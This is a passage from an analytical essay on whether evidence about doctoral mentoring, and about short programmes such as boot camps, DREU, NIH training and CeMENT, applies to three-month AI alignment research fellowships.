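Generalising only the sign of an effect doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a twelve-week treatment is shorter than any in the doctoral data, so its effect may fall outside the range researchers have observed. Egami and Hartman think differences in treatments and outcomes are generally harder to deal with than differences in people. They recommend designing a study so that its treatment and outcomes resemble the ones that matter, because there is no general way to correct a mismatch afterwards without very strong assumptions. Someone planning a study of fellowships could follow this advice, but the doctoral data have already been collected.

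### Supporting conditions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause produces its effect only under the right supporting conditions. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, but researchers who study matches in ordinary air may never mention the oxygen.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives examples from public policy. Free bed nets reduce malaria where people hang them over their beds, but people in some places may use them to catch fish. Smaller classes help pupils more when the teachers are good. Extra lessons may help pupils revise in one school, while in another their classmates look down on them for needing help, and their results get worse. Reweighting can adjust for differences in teacher quality in the class-size example, provided teacher quality matters in the same way in both places. It doesn't work for the extra lessons, because the same lessons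 help in one school and do harm in the other.

Something like this could happen with research experience. Novices might gain more than experienced people from a five-year doctorate, since they have more to learn and plenty of time. In a twelve-week programme, a novice may still be learning to use the tools at the end, while an experienced fellow may be able to turn the mentor's advice into a paper. Suppose the invented gains were reversed, with 5 points for novices and 20 for everyone else. The fellowship with 40% novices would then gain 14 points on average, and one with 80% novices only 8. An organiser who admitted more novices because of the doctoral pattern would therefore lower the average gain from mentoring.

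Other supporting conditions are easy to overlook because every university has them. A recommendation letter helps if the people hiring read letters and recognise the writer's name. Advice to take on a slow, difficult problem helps someone with several years of funding but might ruin a twelve-week project.

A successful programme can also change the conditions it relied on. Trott quotes the case of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first nearly everyone was better off. But landowners then needed to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. Fellowships could have a milder version of this problem. A reference from a well-known mentor helps an applicant less if most other applicants have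 one too, so findings from early cohorts may not hold for much larger ones.

Research has also changed, and most of the doctoral records predate AI systems that write research code. These systems might make mentors matter less by replacing some of the technical help they used to give. But they might equally let a fellow run in a week experiments that once took a term, which would make it more important to have a mentor who can tell which experiments are worth running. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on how long social-science findings stay valid, argues for doing more simple quantitative description, partly because researchers can keep it up to date with far fewer resources than causal studies.

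### Comparing mechanisms, and the circle

Many people who extrapolate assume that a result carries over unless they know of a reason why it shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the two settings, because they then know of the fewest differences.

Steel prefers to compare mechanisms. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces on stored food. It caused liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers wanted to know which animal humans resembled. They couldn't deliberately expose people to it. They also couldn't rely on cancer rates among people who had already eaten it, because many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer.

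Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize the poison. The first stage was similar in all three species. At the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also caused the same characteristic mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing.

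An obvious objection is what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Before relying on rats, one must know that the mechanism is alike in humans, but someone who had traced the whole mechanism in humans would already know whether aflatoxin gives them cancer and wouldn't need the rats. Similarly, to show that a fellowship improves people's judgement of problems in the way a doctorate might, one could compare the judgement of fellows who had different mentors, or none, but anyone with that comparison could largely ignore the doctoral studies.

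Steel replies that researchers need to check only the stages of the mechanism where the two settings are likely to differ. A late stage is especially informative if every effect has to pass through it. If the effect reaches that stage in both settings, earlier differences can't have blocked it. Partial evidence about the target setting can therefore be enough to justify inferring the rest from the setting already studied. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which uses the development of statins as a case study, likewise concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

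Khosrowi accepts that this can work for aflatoxin, although he notes that not everyone agrees the research escaped the circle. He objects to using it for policies that nobody has tried yet. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer, so researchers could look for traces of the mechanism. If nobody in a district has ever received a free bed net, its health records hold no traces of what free bed nets do. Researchers would have to hand out nets to get those traces, and they could then count the malaria cases directly.

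Only part of the causal chain from mentoring to later outcomes can be checked in alignment fellowships so far. MATS has run cohorts since late 2021, so its organisers can check earlier links, such as whether former fellows still work with people they met through a mentor. Evidence on outcomes that take decades, such as major prizes, doesn't exist yet. A proposed change to a programme, such as doubling its length, is an untried policy even if the programme is well established.

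For untried policies, Khosrowi suggests using evidence that economists tend to neglect. Researchers can test part of the mechanism alone, for instance by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, or ask people what they would do with a net. Similarly, fellowship organisers could ask employers how much weight they give a mentor's reference, and get a rough answer without running a cohort. Khosrowi admits that people misjudge their own future behaviour and sometimes have reasons to mislead. For example, a fellow who hopes for a reference has a reason to praise the mentor.

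Mentoring is harder to trace than aflatoxin in one respect. Its five possible mechanisms operate in parallel, so there may be no single late stage that every benefit passes through. For example, a fellow can get a job because of the mentor's name without having learned anything, or become a much better researcher without getting a job. Each mechanism therefore has to be compared separately. For research skill, a good late stage to check would be whether former fellows can finish a second project without the mentor.

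### A transfer can fail at two points

Reiss (2017) describes the usual view of extrapolation, in which a researcher makes two inferences, first about the people or system in the study and then from them to the target. Everything from the transport formula to the aflatoxin case concerns the second inference, but with mentoring the first is already in doubt.

The formula starts from `P(y | do(x), z)`, the result of assigning people a treatment. Most evidence from the large doctoral studies is closer to `P(y | x, z)`, the success of people who ended up with a certain kind of mentor, which mixes any mentor effect with selection effects. Ma and colleagues' matching reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it. A finding from these studies can therefore fail to carry over because the mentor didn't cause the difference, or because the mentor did cause it but a fellowship lacks something the effect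 depended on. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding has a 60% chance of being causal and a 50% chance of carrying over if it is. The chance that it is causal and carries over is then only 30%.

A finding that fails at the first point may still help with prediction. If strong applicants tend to choose mentors who pick unusual problems, the choice of mentor could help forecast who will do well, in a fellowship as in a doctorate, even if those mentors teach nothing special. But this works only when applicants choose their own mentors. If an organiser reads the finding as advice and assigns fellows to mentors of that kind, a fellow's mentor no longer indicates how strong the fellow is.

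### Three questions for each mechanism

Whether a particular mechanism could work in a fellowship depends mostly on three questions.

- **Does it need time?** A mentor can introduce a fellow to a future colleague in an afternoon. Learning to judge problems may take longer, if it means waiting to see which ones turn out well.
- **Does it need a senior mentor?** Someone two years out of training can often find the bug in an experiment. A fellow who wants to borrow a reputation needs a mentor who has one.
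- **Does it need academic institutions?** Knowing how to run a controlled experiment is useful in a company or a university. A professor's standing with other professors may count for less with an employer who has never heard of them.

If the answer to all three questions is no, the mechanism may well carry over to fellowships, provided it was real in doctorates. If any answer is yes, an organiser would want evidence from fellowships before relying on it.

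## Can a few months of mentoring change a researcher's skills or career?

Whether a benefit needs time depends on how it varies with the amount of mentoring someone receives. That amount can be measured in months in a programme or hours with the mentor. A doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours in five years. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour and a half a week gets 18 hours in twelve weeks. These figures are illustrative but close to what many students and fellows get.

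If every hour is equally useful, the fellow gets 18/225 of the doctoral benefit, or 8%. But the first few hours could be worth far more than the later ones. One simple curve with this shape is

`B(h) = 1 − exp(−h/20)`

where `h` is the number of hours and `B(h)` is the share of the maximum benefit someone has gained so far. Under this curve, the first 20 hours bring 63% of the maximum and the next 20 only another 23%. The fellow would end up with 59%, and the doctoral student would have nearly everything long before finishing the thesis.

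The benefit could also grow slowly at first and then faster. With `B(h) = 1 − exp(−(h/100)²)`, the fellow would get only 3% of what the doctoral student gets.

| Contact with the mentor | All hours equal | Early hours worth most | Early hours worth least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (one a week for 12 weeks) | 5% | 45% | 1% |
| 18 hours (one and a half a week for 12 weeks) | 8% | 59% | 3% |
| 38 hours (one a week, with a six-month extension) | 17% | 85% | 14% |
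| 64 hours (one a week, with a twelve-month extension) | 28% | 96% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of what a doctoral student gains from 225 hours. They depend heavily on the invented constants 20 and 100. For example, changing the constant in the first formula from 20 to 100 would lower an 18-hour fellow's share from 59% to 18%.

The best way to divide a mentor's time depends on whether the early or later hours of mentoring help more. A mentor with 225 hours could take one doctoral student, or twelve or thirteen fellows for 18 hours each. If early hours help most, the fellows would together gain about 7.4 times as much as the student. If early hours help least, the fellows would together gain 0.4 times as much, and the mentor would do better to take fewer people for longer.

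No doctoral study shows how the benefits of mentoring change with its length, so the evidence has to come from shorter programmes for other groups, including new doctoral students, undergraduates, physicians, high-school students and young professors. Some benefits may also take longer to appear than others, so a programme could be long enough to provide contacts but too short to teach much.

### Boot camps for new doctoral students

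The most discouraging results come from the life sciences. Many American universities run boot camps of two days to two weeks, or "bridge" programmes of four to eight weeks, to teach new doctoral students research skills and introduce them to academic life. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 doctoral students at 53 institutions for two years, including 48 who had attended a boot camp or bridge programme just before or just after their first year.

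Feldon and colleagues tested skill directly by having each student submit a research proposal or report they had written alone, before the doctorate and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists with PhDs scored each piece without knowing who wrote it, giving 0 to 3 points for skills such as framing a testable hypothesis and designing an experiment. The researchers also verified students' publications and surveyed them about their confidence, their advisors and their sense of belonging.

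The study made 115 comparisons between students who had attended the programmes and students who had not. If the programmes made no difference, about six comparisons would be expected to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only two did with one set of adjustments and four with another. All of these favoured students who had not attended, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study detected no benefit even for the skills the programmes most often taught, such as data analysis and experimental design.

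Feldon and colleagues suggest two reasons. People learn more when they spread practice out. In a comparison they cite, college students who took a statistics course over six months did better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Research skills also seem to build on one another, so students improve little at experimental design until they can use the literature and frame a hypothesis. A boot camp that starts with experimental design may come too early for students who lack those skills. If that is right, fellows who arrive with some research experience should get more from a short programme than beginners.

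Word replied on behalf of The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches coding and data skills to researchers, often in two-day workshops. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, she objected that 48 participants were too few, especially as their programmes probably had different aims. If ten students attended programmes that were good at socialising newcomers and another ten attended programmes that were good at teaching writing, averaging their results could hide both successes. She added that everyone in the study went on to a doctorate, where students who had missed the boot camp may have learned the same material. Some of her colleagues doubted that two years was long enough for students to mature as researchers.

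Word is partly right about the numbers. With 48 people in one group and 246 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. For a subgroup of 12 people from one kind of programme, the difference would have to be about 0.83 for the same chance of detection, which is a large effect to expect from a two-week course. But for the skills that the programmes most often taught, most p-values were between 0.7 and 0.9, which corresponds to differences of roughly 0.02 to 0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects on those skills but weak evidence against modest ones, so "Null effects" is too strong a title.

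Her point about the doctorate matters more for fellowships. Feldon and colleagues measured whether a boot camp adds anything for people who were about to get years of training anyway. A fellow who goes straight into a job may never get that training, so an early gain that would disappear among doctoral students could last for a fellow.

The Carpentries' evidence is weaker than the study it was meant to answer. In a survey of 530 past participants, 77% said they were more confident with the tools their workshop covered. Word argues, probably rightly, that people can reasonably report on their own confidence and working habits. However, the survey had no comparison group, so some participants might have learned the tools without a workshop. Feldon and colleagues also cite research in which learners rated intensive teaching as more effective than it was. Word accepts that the same hours of teaching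 work better when they are spread out, and defends short courses mainly for people who can't get anything longer.

New doctoral students are fairly similar to the less experienced alignment fellows, but a boot camp consists largely of teaching, while a fellow spends about 480 hours over twelve weeks working on a research project.

### One year or two?

A better test of duration would give people the same kind of training for different lengths of time. Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program*, came close to this with one-year and two-year versions of a programme at California State University, Long Beach. Both versions gave undergraduates paid research with a faculty mentor, group sessions and help preparing for graduate school. The one-year version had 64 students and the two-year version had 53.

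By the end, the two-year students rated their research skills 0.28 points higher on a six-point scale than the one-year students did, after adjusting for their starting point and background. Among students with publication data, 12 of 46 in the two-year version had published (26.1%), compared with 6 of 62 in the one-year version (9.7%).

Yet about 36% of the one-year students enrolled in a doctoral programme, compared with 26% of the two-year students. Vu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, mostly because there were so few students. The raw figures are compatible with anything from a 7-point advantage for the longer programme to a 26-point advantage for the shorter one.

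The programme didn't assign students to its two versions at random. The one-year version was for people who joined later in their degree, and staff chose them partly because they already had some research experience, so they may have needed less training to reach graduate school. The publication figures have a more basic problem. Vu and colleagues counted papers over the last two years of college, but the one-year students spent only one of those years in the programme. A longer programme also leaves more time for a paper to get through review.

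Even the shorter version lasted about as long as a twelve-week fellowship with a nine-month extension, so the comparison can't show how much people learn in the first three months. An earlier survey that Vu and colleagues review is more relevant. It covered students at four stages of a two-year programme. Their ratings of their own writing rose steadily, but their ratings of their data analysis and statistical skills peaked after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year, and then rose again. Vu and colleagues think the students may have overestimated their early gains. Fellowships that survey fellows in the final week would be asking at about the same stage, when fellows may also overestimate their skills.

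### Ten weeks of research in computing

Distributed Research Experiences for Undergraduates (DREU) resembles an alignment fellowship more closely than a boot camp does. It matches computing students with a faculty mentor for up to ten summer weeks at the mentor's university. Students work on a real project, see professors and graduate students every day, and receive $700 a week, according to the University of Hawaii's *Distributed Research Experiences for Undergraduates (DREU)* (2024).

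The Computing Research Association (CRA) compared participants in its DREU programme and CREU, a sister programme that runs during the academic year, with other computing students who were about to graduate between 2011 and 2018. In *C/DREU Students Continue to Pursue a Graduate Degree in Computing* (2022), CRA reports that 36% of participants were going on to graduate school, compared with 20% of students from other research programmes and 9% of students who had not been in one. CRA matched the groups on ethnicity, gender, parents' education and the highest degree their college awarded.

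Students from DREU and CREU applied to graduate school at a similar rate to students from other research programmes (79% and 71%), so the difference in attendance arose mainly after they applied. About 46% of applicants from DREU and CREU were going on to graduate school, compared with 28% of applicants from other programmes. A recommendation from a mentor at another university or a stronger research record could explain this. But DREU is highly selective and CRA did not match students on grades, so the programme may have chosen students whom graduate schools would have admitted anyway.

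CRA's *Twice as Many CREU/DREU Students Attend Graduate School* (2016), an earlier round of the comparison with 98 students in each matched group, also found that participants were more likely to plan on a PhD. None of these figures shows whether ten weeks made anyone better at research. CRA's *DREU Students Report Enhanced Awareness of Graduate School and Career Opportunities* (2023) does cover what students learned about careers. It surveyed participants before and after the summer of 2022, and they reported a better understanding of graduate school and computing jobs afterward.

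DREU closely resembles alignment fellowships in length and field, since the fellowships also attract people with computing backgrounds. The main difference is that DREU students are undergraduates, while many fellows have already made the decision about graduate school that CRA used as its outcome.

### Two years at the National Institutes of Health

The largest career effects come from a programme that lasted much longer than a summer. From 1953, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) brought young physicians to its Maryland campus to do research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War, a place in the programme also counted as military service. Many physicians who would otherwise have gone straight into practice applied to avoid being sent to the war.

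*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced the careers of 3,075 male medical graduates who applied to the NIH's Associate Training Programs between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. Adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that attendees were about twice as likely to take a research job after training. In the raw data, 69% of attendees and 46% of non-attendees took research jobs. The ratio of these percentages is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.6, so "twice as likely" probably refers to adjusted odds. Attendees also published more, won more grants, and had over 75% higher odds of joining the scientific elite, defined by major prizes, awards and academy membership.

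This comparison handles selection better than most of the doctoral studies because everyone in it had wanted a place and passed a first screening, and the people making the final choice had little information to judge them by. Donald Fredrickson, a member of the selection committee, recalled that very few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, a future Nobel laureate, believed his background in literature mattered more than his interest in the laboratory's subject, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues never talked about books. The comparison is closer to a randomized experiment the more arbitrary such decisions were.

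They weren't entirely arbitrary, though. Attendees were more likely to have a PhD and had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes, compared with 2.9 for the others, which suggests they were keener. Azoulay and colleagues reweighted the data to remove the measured differences, but they could not adjust for enthusiasm or ability that the records didn't capture.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that attendees kept doing the kind of research the NIH specialised in throughout their careers. This was research that connects laboratory work with disease in patients, now called translational research, and the study identified it from the subject headings on medical papers. The finding is the best evidence from the short-programme studies that mentors and colleagues can change which problems someone works on. It is only indirect evidence about judgement, because a researcher can keep choosing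 one type of problem without choosing good problems.

Physicians normally stayed for two years and could stay for a third. Two years is more than eight times as long as a twelve-week fellowship, and longer than the fifteen months a MATS fellow spends there with the longest extension. The results from Azoulay and colleagues make it likely that training much shorter than a five-year doctorate can redirect a career, but they don't provide an estimate for three months. The physicians also had more room to change direction than most fellows do, because the draft had pushed many of them towards research, while people who apply for an alignment fellowship usually want to do alignment research already.

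### Summer programmes for high-school students

Two trials of short programmes assigned people at random. One involved high-school students from groups under-represented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) assigned applicants to a control group or to one of three programmes at an elite technical university: six weeks on campus, one week on campus, or six months online with a short visit. The sample was 2,084 students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. The Journal of Human Resources has since published the work as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (2026).

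In the control group, 52% of students earned a STEM degree within six years. The share was 64% among students with a place in the six-week programme and the same for the one-week programme. It was 55% for the online programme, a difference from the control group that could be due to chance. One week did as well as six on this measure, as one would expect if most of the benefit came early.

The comparison between the one-week and six-week programmes is less secure than the comparison with the control group, because application scores partly determined who could attend which programme. Cohodes and colleagues therefore had to make extra assumptions to use the full sample. The paper's emphasis also changed between versions. The original abstract highlighted the most intensive programme, which raised the rate of STEM degrees within four years by 33%. The equal figures for one and six weeks come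 from a 2024 revision and cover six years.

Cohodes and colleagues think the programmes worked mainly by changing where students applied to college. Students learned how applications worked, aimed higher, and more often went to universities where most people graduate. Their study skills improved only a little. They also found possible evidence that a place in the six-week programme impressed the host university's admissions office, which would be a case of borrowed reputation.

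Better colleges may not fully explain these results. None of the programmes raised the share of students with any bachelor's degree by more than 9 percentage points, but the two on campus raised the share with a STEM degree by 12. If these estimates are right, some students must have graduated in STEM instead of another subject because of the programmes. That could reflect stronger commitment to the field, or just more students attending technical universities.

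High-school students choosing a college are very different from alignment fellows, so it would be a mistake to apply the 12-point figure to a fellowship. The timing of these programmes is more relevant, because they reached people just before an important decision, when a little information could make a lasting difference. A fellowship may do the same for an engineer who doesn't know which alignment organisations are hiring or what they look for.

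### Two days for women in economics

The other randomised trial tested the shortest programme and produced some of the most striking results. The programme, CeMENT, is a two-day mentoring workshop for female economists in junior faculty jobs, run by a committee of the American Economic Association. Participants sit in groups of four or five with one or two senior women from the same research area, and each group spends about an hour discussing each member's paper. Panels of senior economists cover publishing, grants, tenure and family life. The workshop takes perhaps 16 hours in total, about as long as a fellow spends with a mentor over twelve weeks, and only about one of those hours is about the participant's own work.

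More women applied than the workshop could take, so from 2004 to 2014 the organisers drew lots within each research area. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) follows up 202 women who won a place and 163 who did not, between four and fourteen years later. Of the 163, 28 reapplied and attended a later workshop, which the researchers corrected for using the original lottery. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

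| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of the workshop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11 points (0 to 22) |
| Tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments | 13% | +9 points (1 to 17) |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 points (−17 to 6) |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) |
| Publications in the top five journals before tenure | 0.3 | +0.2 (0.0 to 0.4) |

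More of the women who attended stayed in academic careers, and more had tenure at highly ranked departments. Fewer had tenure at unranked ones, so the share with tenure anywhere did not rise. These are large effects for two days, and several of the confidence intervals barely exclude zero. The researchers also tested many outcomes and registered the trial after it had begun, so the overall pattern is more believable than any single estimate. They describe an increase in research grants as significant, but the estimate (0.15 grants, with a standard error of 0.093) falls short of the usual threshold.

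An hour of comments on one paper probably didn't make anyone a much better economist. The workshop's designers also hoped to provide role models, information and a network. Ginther and colleagues know of many participants who stayed in touch for years, so the support those women received lasted much longer than the two-day workshop.

Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, tried to separate the effect of the workshop's network from the effect of its information. Women who attended had three more coauthors before tenure than women in the control group. The workshop still seemed to increase publications after Ginther and Na adjusted for these extra coauthors, so they conclude that information also helped. This is plausible, but their method can't establish it. An introduction can lead to advice or a seminar invitation without producing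 a joint paper, so counting coauthors misses some of the network's effect. Publishing more papers can also bring more coauthors, so the adjustment could remove some of the workshop's effect that didn't come from networking.

The CeMENT participants already had PhDs, research jobs and papers in progress. According to the research behind the workshop, they often lacked access to mentors and networks in a profession where women are a minority. A physicist or an experienced machine learning engineer who is new to alignment may be in a similar position, able to do the work but unsure whom to ask about it. A fellow who has never finished a research project needs basic research training, which CeMENT did not try to provide.

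### Which benefits come quickly?

The doctoral studies suggest five mechanisms, and the two randomised trials suggest adding a sixth, which is information about how a career works, such as which jobs exist and what the people hiring want.

| Benefit | Shortest programme with evidence of it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information about careers | Two days (CeMENT) | Nobody varied the information separately from everything else |
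| Contacts | Two days (CeMENT) | The contacts continued for years |
| Commitment | One week (STEM programmes) | Students also went to different colleges |
| Borrowed reputation | Six weeks (STEM programmes) | Tentative, and concerns the host's own admissions |
| Research skill | Two years, compared with one (Long Beach) | Self-ratings, with no random assignment |
| Judgement of problems | Two to three years (NIH) | Measured the type of research, not how good the choices were |

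People seem to gain information and contacts quickly, and perhaps commitment too, while skill and judgement seem to take longer. The evidence for the quick benefits is better, and includes two randomised trials in which short programmes changed people's careers, although the researchers had to infer how.

Skill and judgement may seem slow to develop partly because nobody has tested them well over short periods. Feldon and colleagues scored skill properly, but few of their students had attended a programme, and those programmes were not mentored research. The evaluations of summer research in computing looked at graduate school rather than skill. None of these studies compared scores of people's research before and after three months of full-time work with a mentor, which is the evidence needed to judge a fellowship's effect on skill.

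Contact hours with a mentor may also be a poor measure of how much skill a fellow can gain. People learn research partly by doing it, and a fellow gets about 480 hours of practice in twelve weeks. If a mentor spots in week three that an experiment can't answer the question, that may save the fellow a month and let them learn more from the remaining weeks. A few well-timed hours of mentoring could therefore improve a fellow's skill a great deal, even if skill grows slowly.

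Judgement about which problems to work on seems less likely to develop that fast. A fellow who chooses a project in week two and presents it in week twelve follows only one choice through to a result, and may not know for another year whether anyone found it useful. A mentor can help by explaining why past projects succeeded or failed, but no study of a short programme has measured whether fellows or students then choose better problems.

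If fellows gain mostly information and contacts, organisers could provide much of that in a few days, for far less than three months of stipends, housing and computing. The case for a full fellowship therefore depends largely on how much skill and commitment fellows gain, and on the value of the research they produce during it.

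## Are young mentors a disadvantage?

The mentor in a three-month alignment fellowship may have been a fellow only two or three years earlier. A university would rarely let someone that new supervise a doctorate, and the large doctoral studies don't cover mentors with so little experience. Some of these studies do compare newer professors with older ones, though, and the newer professors' students do slightly better on most measures.

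### Newer and older professors

The largest comparison is *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026). It linked 250,838 people who finished doctorates at 312 American universities between 2006 and 2019 to their advisors, and then to publication records and faculty lists. Advisors counted as early-career if they were within ten years of their own PhD for most of the student's training, mid-career if they were within 20 years, and late-career if they were beyond that.

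Hong and colleagues used coarsened exact matching, as Ma and colleagues had for future prizewinners, to match students on field, starting year, university rank and whether they had published before the doctorate. The table shows how students of older advisors differed from students of early-career advisors after matching, with 95% intervals. Each measure is relative to the average for the field and year, so −0.060 is a shortfall of 6% of that average.

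| During the doctorate | Mid-career advisor | Late-career advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −0.038 (−0.043 to −0.033) | −0.060 (−0.066 to −0.055) |
| Citations per paper | −0.145 (−0.187 to −0.103) | −0.252 (−0.305 to −0.200) |
| Coauthors per paper | −0.017 (−0.031 to −0.003) | −0.052 (−0.067 to −0.036) |

The gap in papers is small. In a field where people average five papers over the period, a late-career advisor's student would write 0.3 fewer. The gap in citations is larger, at about a quarter of the field average. Both gaps persisted for five years after graduation among students who were still publishing.

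After graduation, the gaps were also wider among the most successful students. The citation shortfall under late-career advisors was 0.078 at the 20th percentile of students and 0.196 at the 80th. Hong and colleagues suggest that able students gain more from a young advisor. But the absolute gap would also be wider at the top if a young advisor raised everyone's citations by the same percentage, because those students already have more citations.

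Students of early-career advisors were also more likely to get a tenured or tenure-track post at an American research university within five years. Hong and colleagues report that their odds were 16.2% higher than those of mid-career advisors' students and 27.5% higher than those of late-career advisors' students. These comparisons appear to be reversed, because the published confidence intervals make sense only if the mid-career and late-career advisors' students had odds that were 16.2% and 27.5% lower. The early-career advantage would then be about 19% and 38%. The raw counts support this reading. In medicine and health, 13.2% of early-career advisors' students got posts, compared with 8.3% of late-career advisors' students. The early-career group's odds were therefore 67% higher, while the published figure is 41.1%.

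Mathematics and computing is the field closest to alignment, and the differences there are modest. Among people who graduated between 2006 and 2015, 13.7% of early-career advisors' students got faculty posts (548 of 4,010), compared with 13.2% for mid-career advisors (706 of 5,362) and 11.6% for late-career advisors (698 of 6,014). With the same correction, the adjusted odds were about 19% higher under an early-career advisor than under a late-career one (interval 6 to 34%). Hong and colleagues report no significant gap between early- and mid-career advisors, and the gap between early- and late-career advisors was no longer significant once they adjusted for the students' own papers and citations. Young advisors' students may therefore get more of these jobs mainly because they publish more.

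Late-career advisors did better at passing on contacts. In mathematics and computing, their students had 24% higher odds (8 to 43%) of continuing to write papers with one of the advisor's coauthors, without the advisor, after graduation. The pattern was similar in engineering and the natural and social sciences, but in medicine and health, early-career advisors' students kept more of these contacts.

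Hong and colleagues also say in their abstract that older advisors help students win posts at top institutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Among students who got faculty posts, they compared placement in three tiers of university for five fields and two advisor career stages, which makes 30 comparisons. One was significant before they adjusted for the students' publications, and three were significant afterwards. Chance would produce one or two. In mathematics and computing, mid-career advisors had an odds ratio of 1.40 (interval 1.001 to 1.966) for placement at universities ranked in the top 11 to 20%. None of the significant results were for the top 10%.

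### Why newer professors might do better

Hong and colleagues suggest that young professors give each student more time and work more directly on the student's projects, partly because they need publications to win tenure. But the study did not measure how much time professors spent with students. Young professors also tend to run smaller groups, and Xing and colleagues found that more mentees from smaller groups stay in academia.

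Selection could bias the results in either direction. Before matching, 23.8% of late-career advisors' students had published before the doctorate, compared with 21.4% of early-career advisors' students. Late-career advisors also worked at slightly higher-ranked universities. If late-career advisors attracted stronger students in ways the data don't capture, the benefit of a young advisor is larger than it looks. But early-career advisors' own papers were already cited more than late-career advisors' papers, which could make the benefit look larger than it is. Matching on advisors' citations removed only 38% of this imbalance, and adjusting for them narrowed but did not eliminate the gap in students' citations.

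Hong and colleagues acknowledge that advisors may also differ in lasting ways that publication records miss. For example, a professor hired in 2010 may have faced stiffer competition than one hired in 1985. To address this, they plan to compare each advisor's earlier students with later ones, which requires data from before 2006. They also note that their outcomes leave out jobs outside American universities and any influence on industry or society.

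Adjusting for advisors' publication records widened the gap in output between younger and older advisors' students. Older advisors publish more, which should help their students publish, so the adjustment removes one of their advantages. Something else must favour younger advisors' students, and more attention from their advisors is a plausible explanation.

### Mathematicians' first and last students

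*The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, an earlier study, looked at when in a mentor's career a student arrived. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) counted how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 went on to train. To estimate how many to expect, they shuffled the genealogy 1,000 times, reassigning mentors among people who had graduated in the same year. In a stricter version, they only swapped mentors who had also graduated in the same year as each other.

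When mentors trained ten or more students, the students they taught in the first third of their careers went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those they taught in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mentors who trained only one or two people trained 37% more than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they studied.

Malmgren and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Prolific mentors might put less into each student as their careers go on, or ambitious students might seek out rising mentors while less ambitious ones choose established names. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also doubt whether the pattern extends beyond mathematics, where people commonly believe that the best work comes early in life.

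The 29% applies to young mathematicians who went on to train at least ten students. Nobody could have identified them with certainty at the time, so the result is less useful for choosing mentors. Malmgren and colleagues report no similar pattern for mentors who went on to train three to nine students.

The number of students someone trains is also a poor measure of the quality of their research, because it depends on having a job at a university that awards doctorates, wanting students, and living long enough to teach many. A mathematician who proved an important theorem while working for a telephone company might have trained none. Malmgren and colleagues did find that members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more students than other mathematicians, and that people who trained more students published more. But those are averages, and an eminent professor may have many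 students simply because eminence attracts them.

These two studies give no reason to think that newer professors are generally worse for doctoral students, and some reason to think they are slightly better.

### Who does the teaching in a laboratory

Doctoral students may learn most from someone other than their professor. In the biological sciences, they spend their days among postdocs and older students, who know how the equipment works and have time to explain it. David Feldon, who led the boot-camp study, tested whether these people affect how much students learn. *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed 336 biology PhD students at 53 American universities for four years.

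Each year, the students submitted research writing they had produced alone, and two raters scored it blind on twelve skills, much as in the boot-camp study. Feldon and colleagues sorted students into low-, medium- and high-skill groups each year and looked at who moved up or stayed at the top. They also identified the 35% of students whose skills grew steadily over the four years.

In their second year, after joining a permanent laboratory, students reported which people in the lab took part in each of ten activities, including discussing ideas, designing experiments and analysing data. Three of the answers predicted progress, one of them on two measures.

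| Who took part | Progress it predicted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs in lab discussions | Steady growth over four years | 4.20 (1.59 to 11.10) |
| Postdocs in lab discussions | A good move between years 3 and 4 | 5.14 (1.69 to 15.60) |
| Senior students in lab discussions | A good move between years 3 and 4 | 4.50 (1.39 to 14.58) |
| Senior students in using the research literature | A good move between years 2 and 3 | 3.85 (1.07 to 13.89) |

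Simply having postdocs in the laboratory did not predict progress, and nor did anything the head of the laboratory did.

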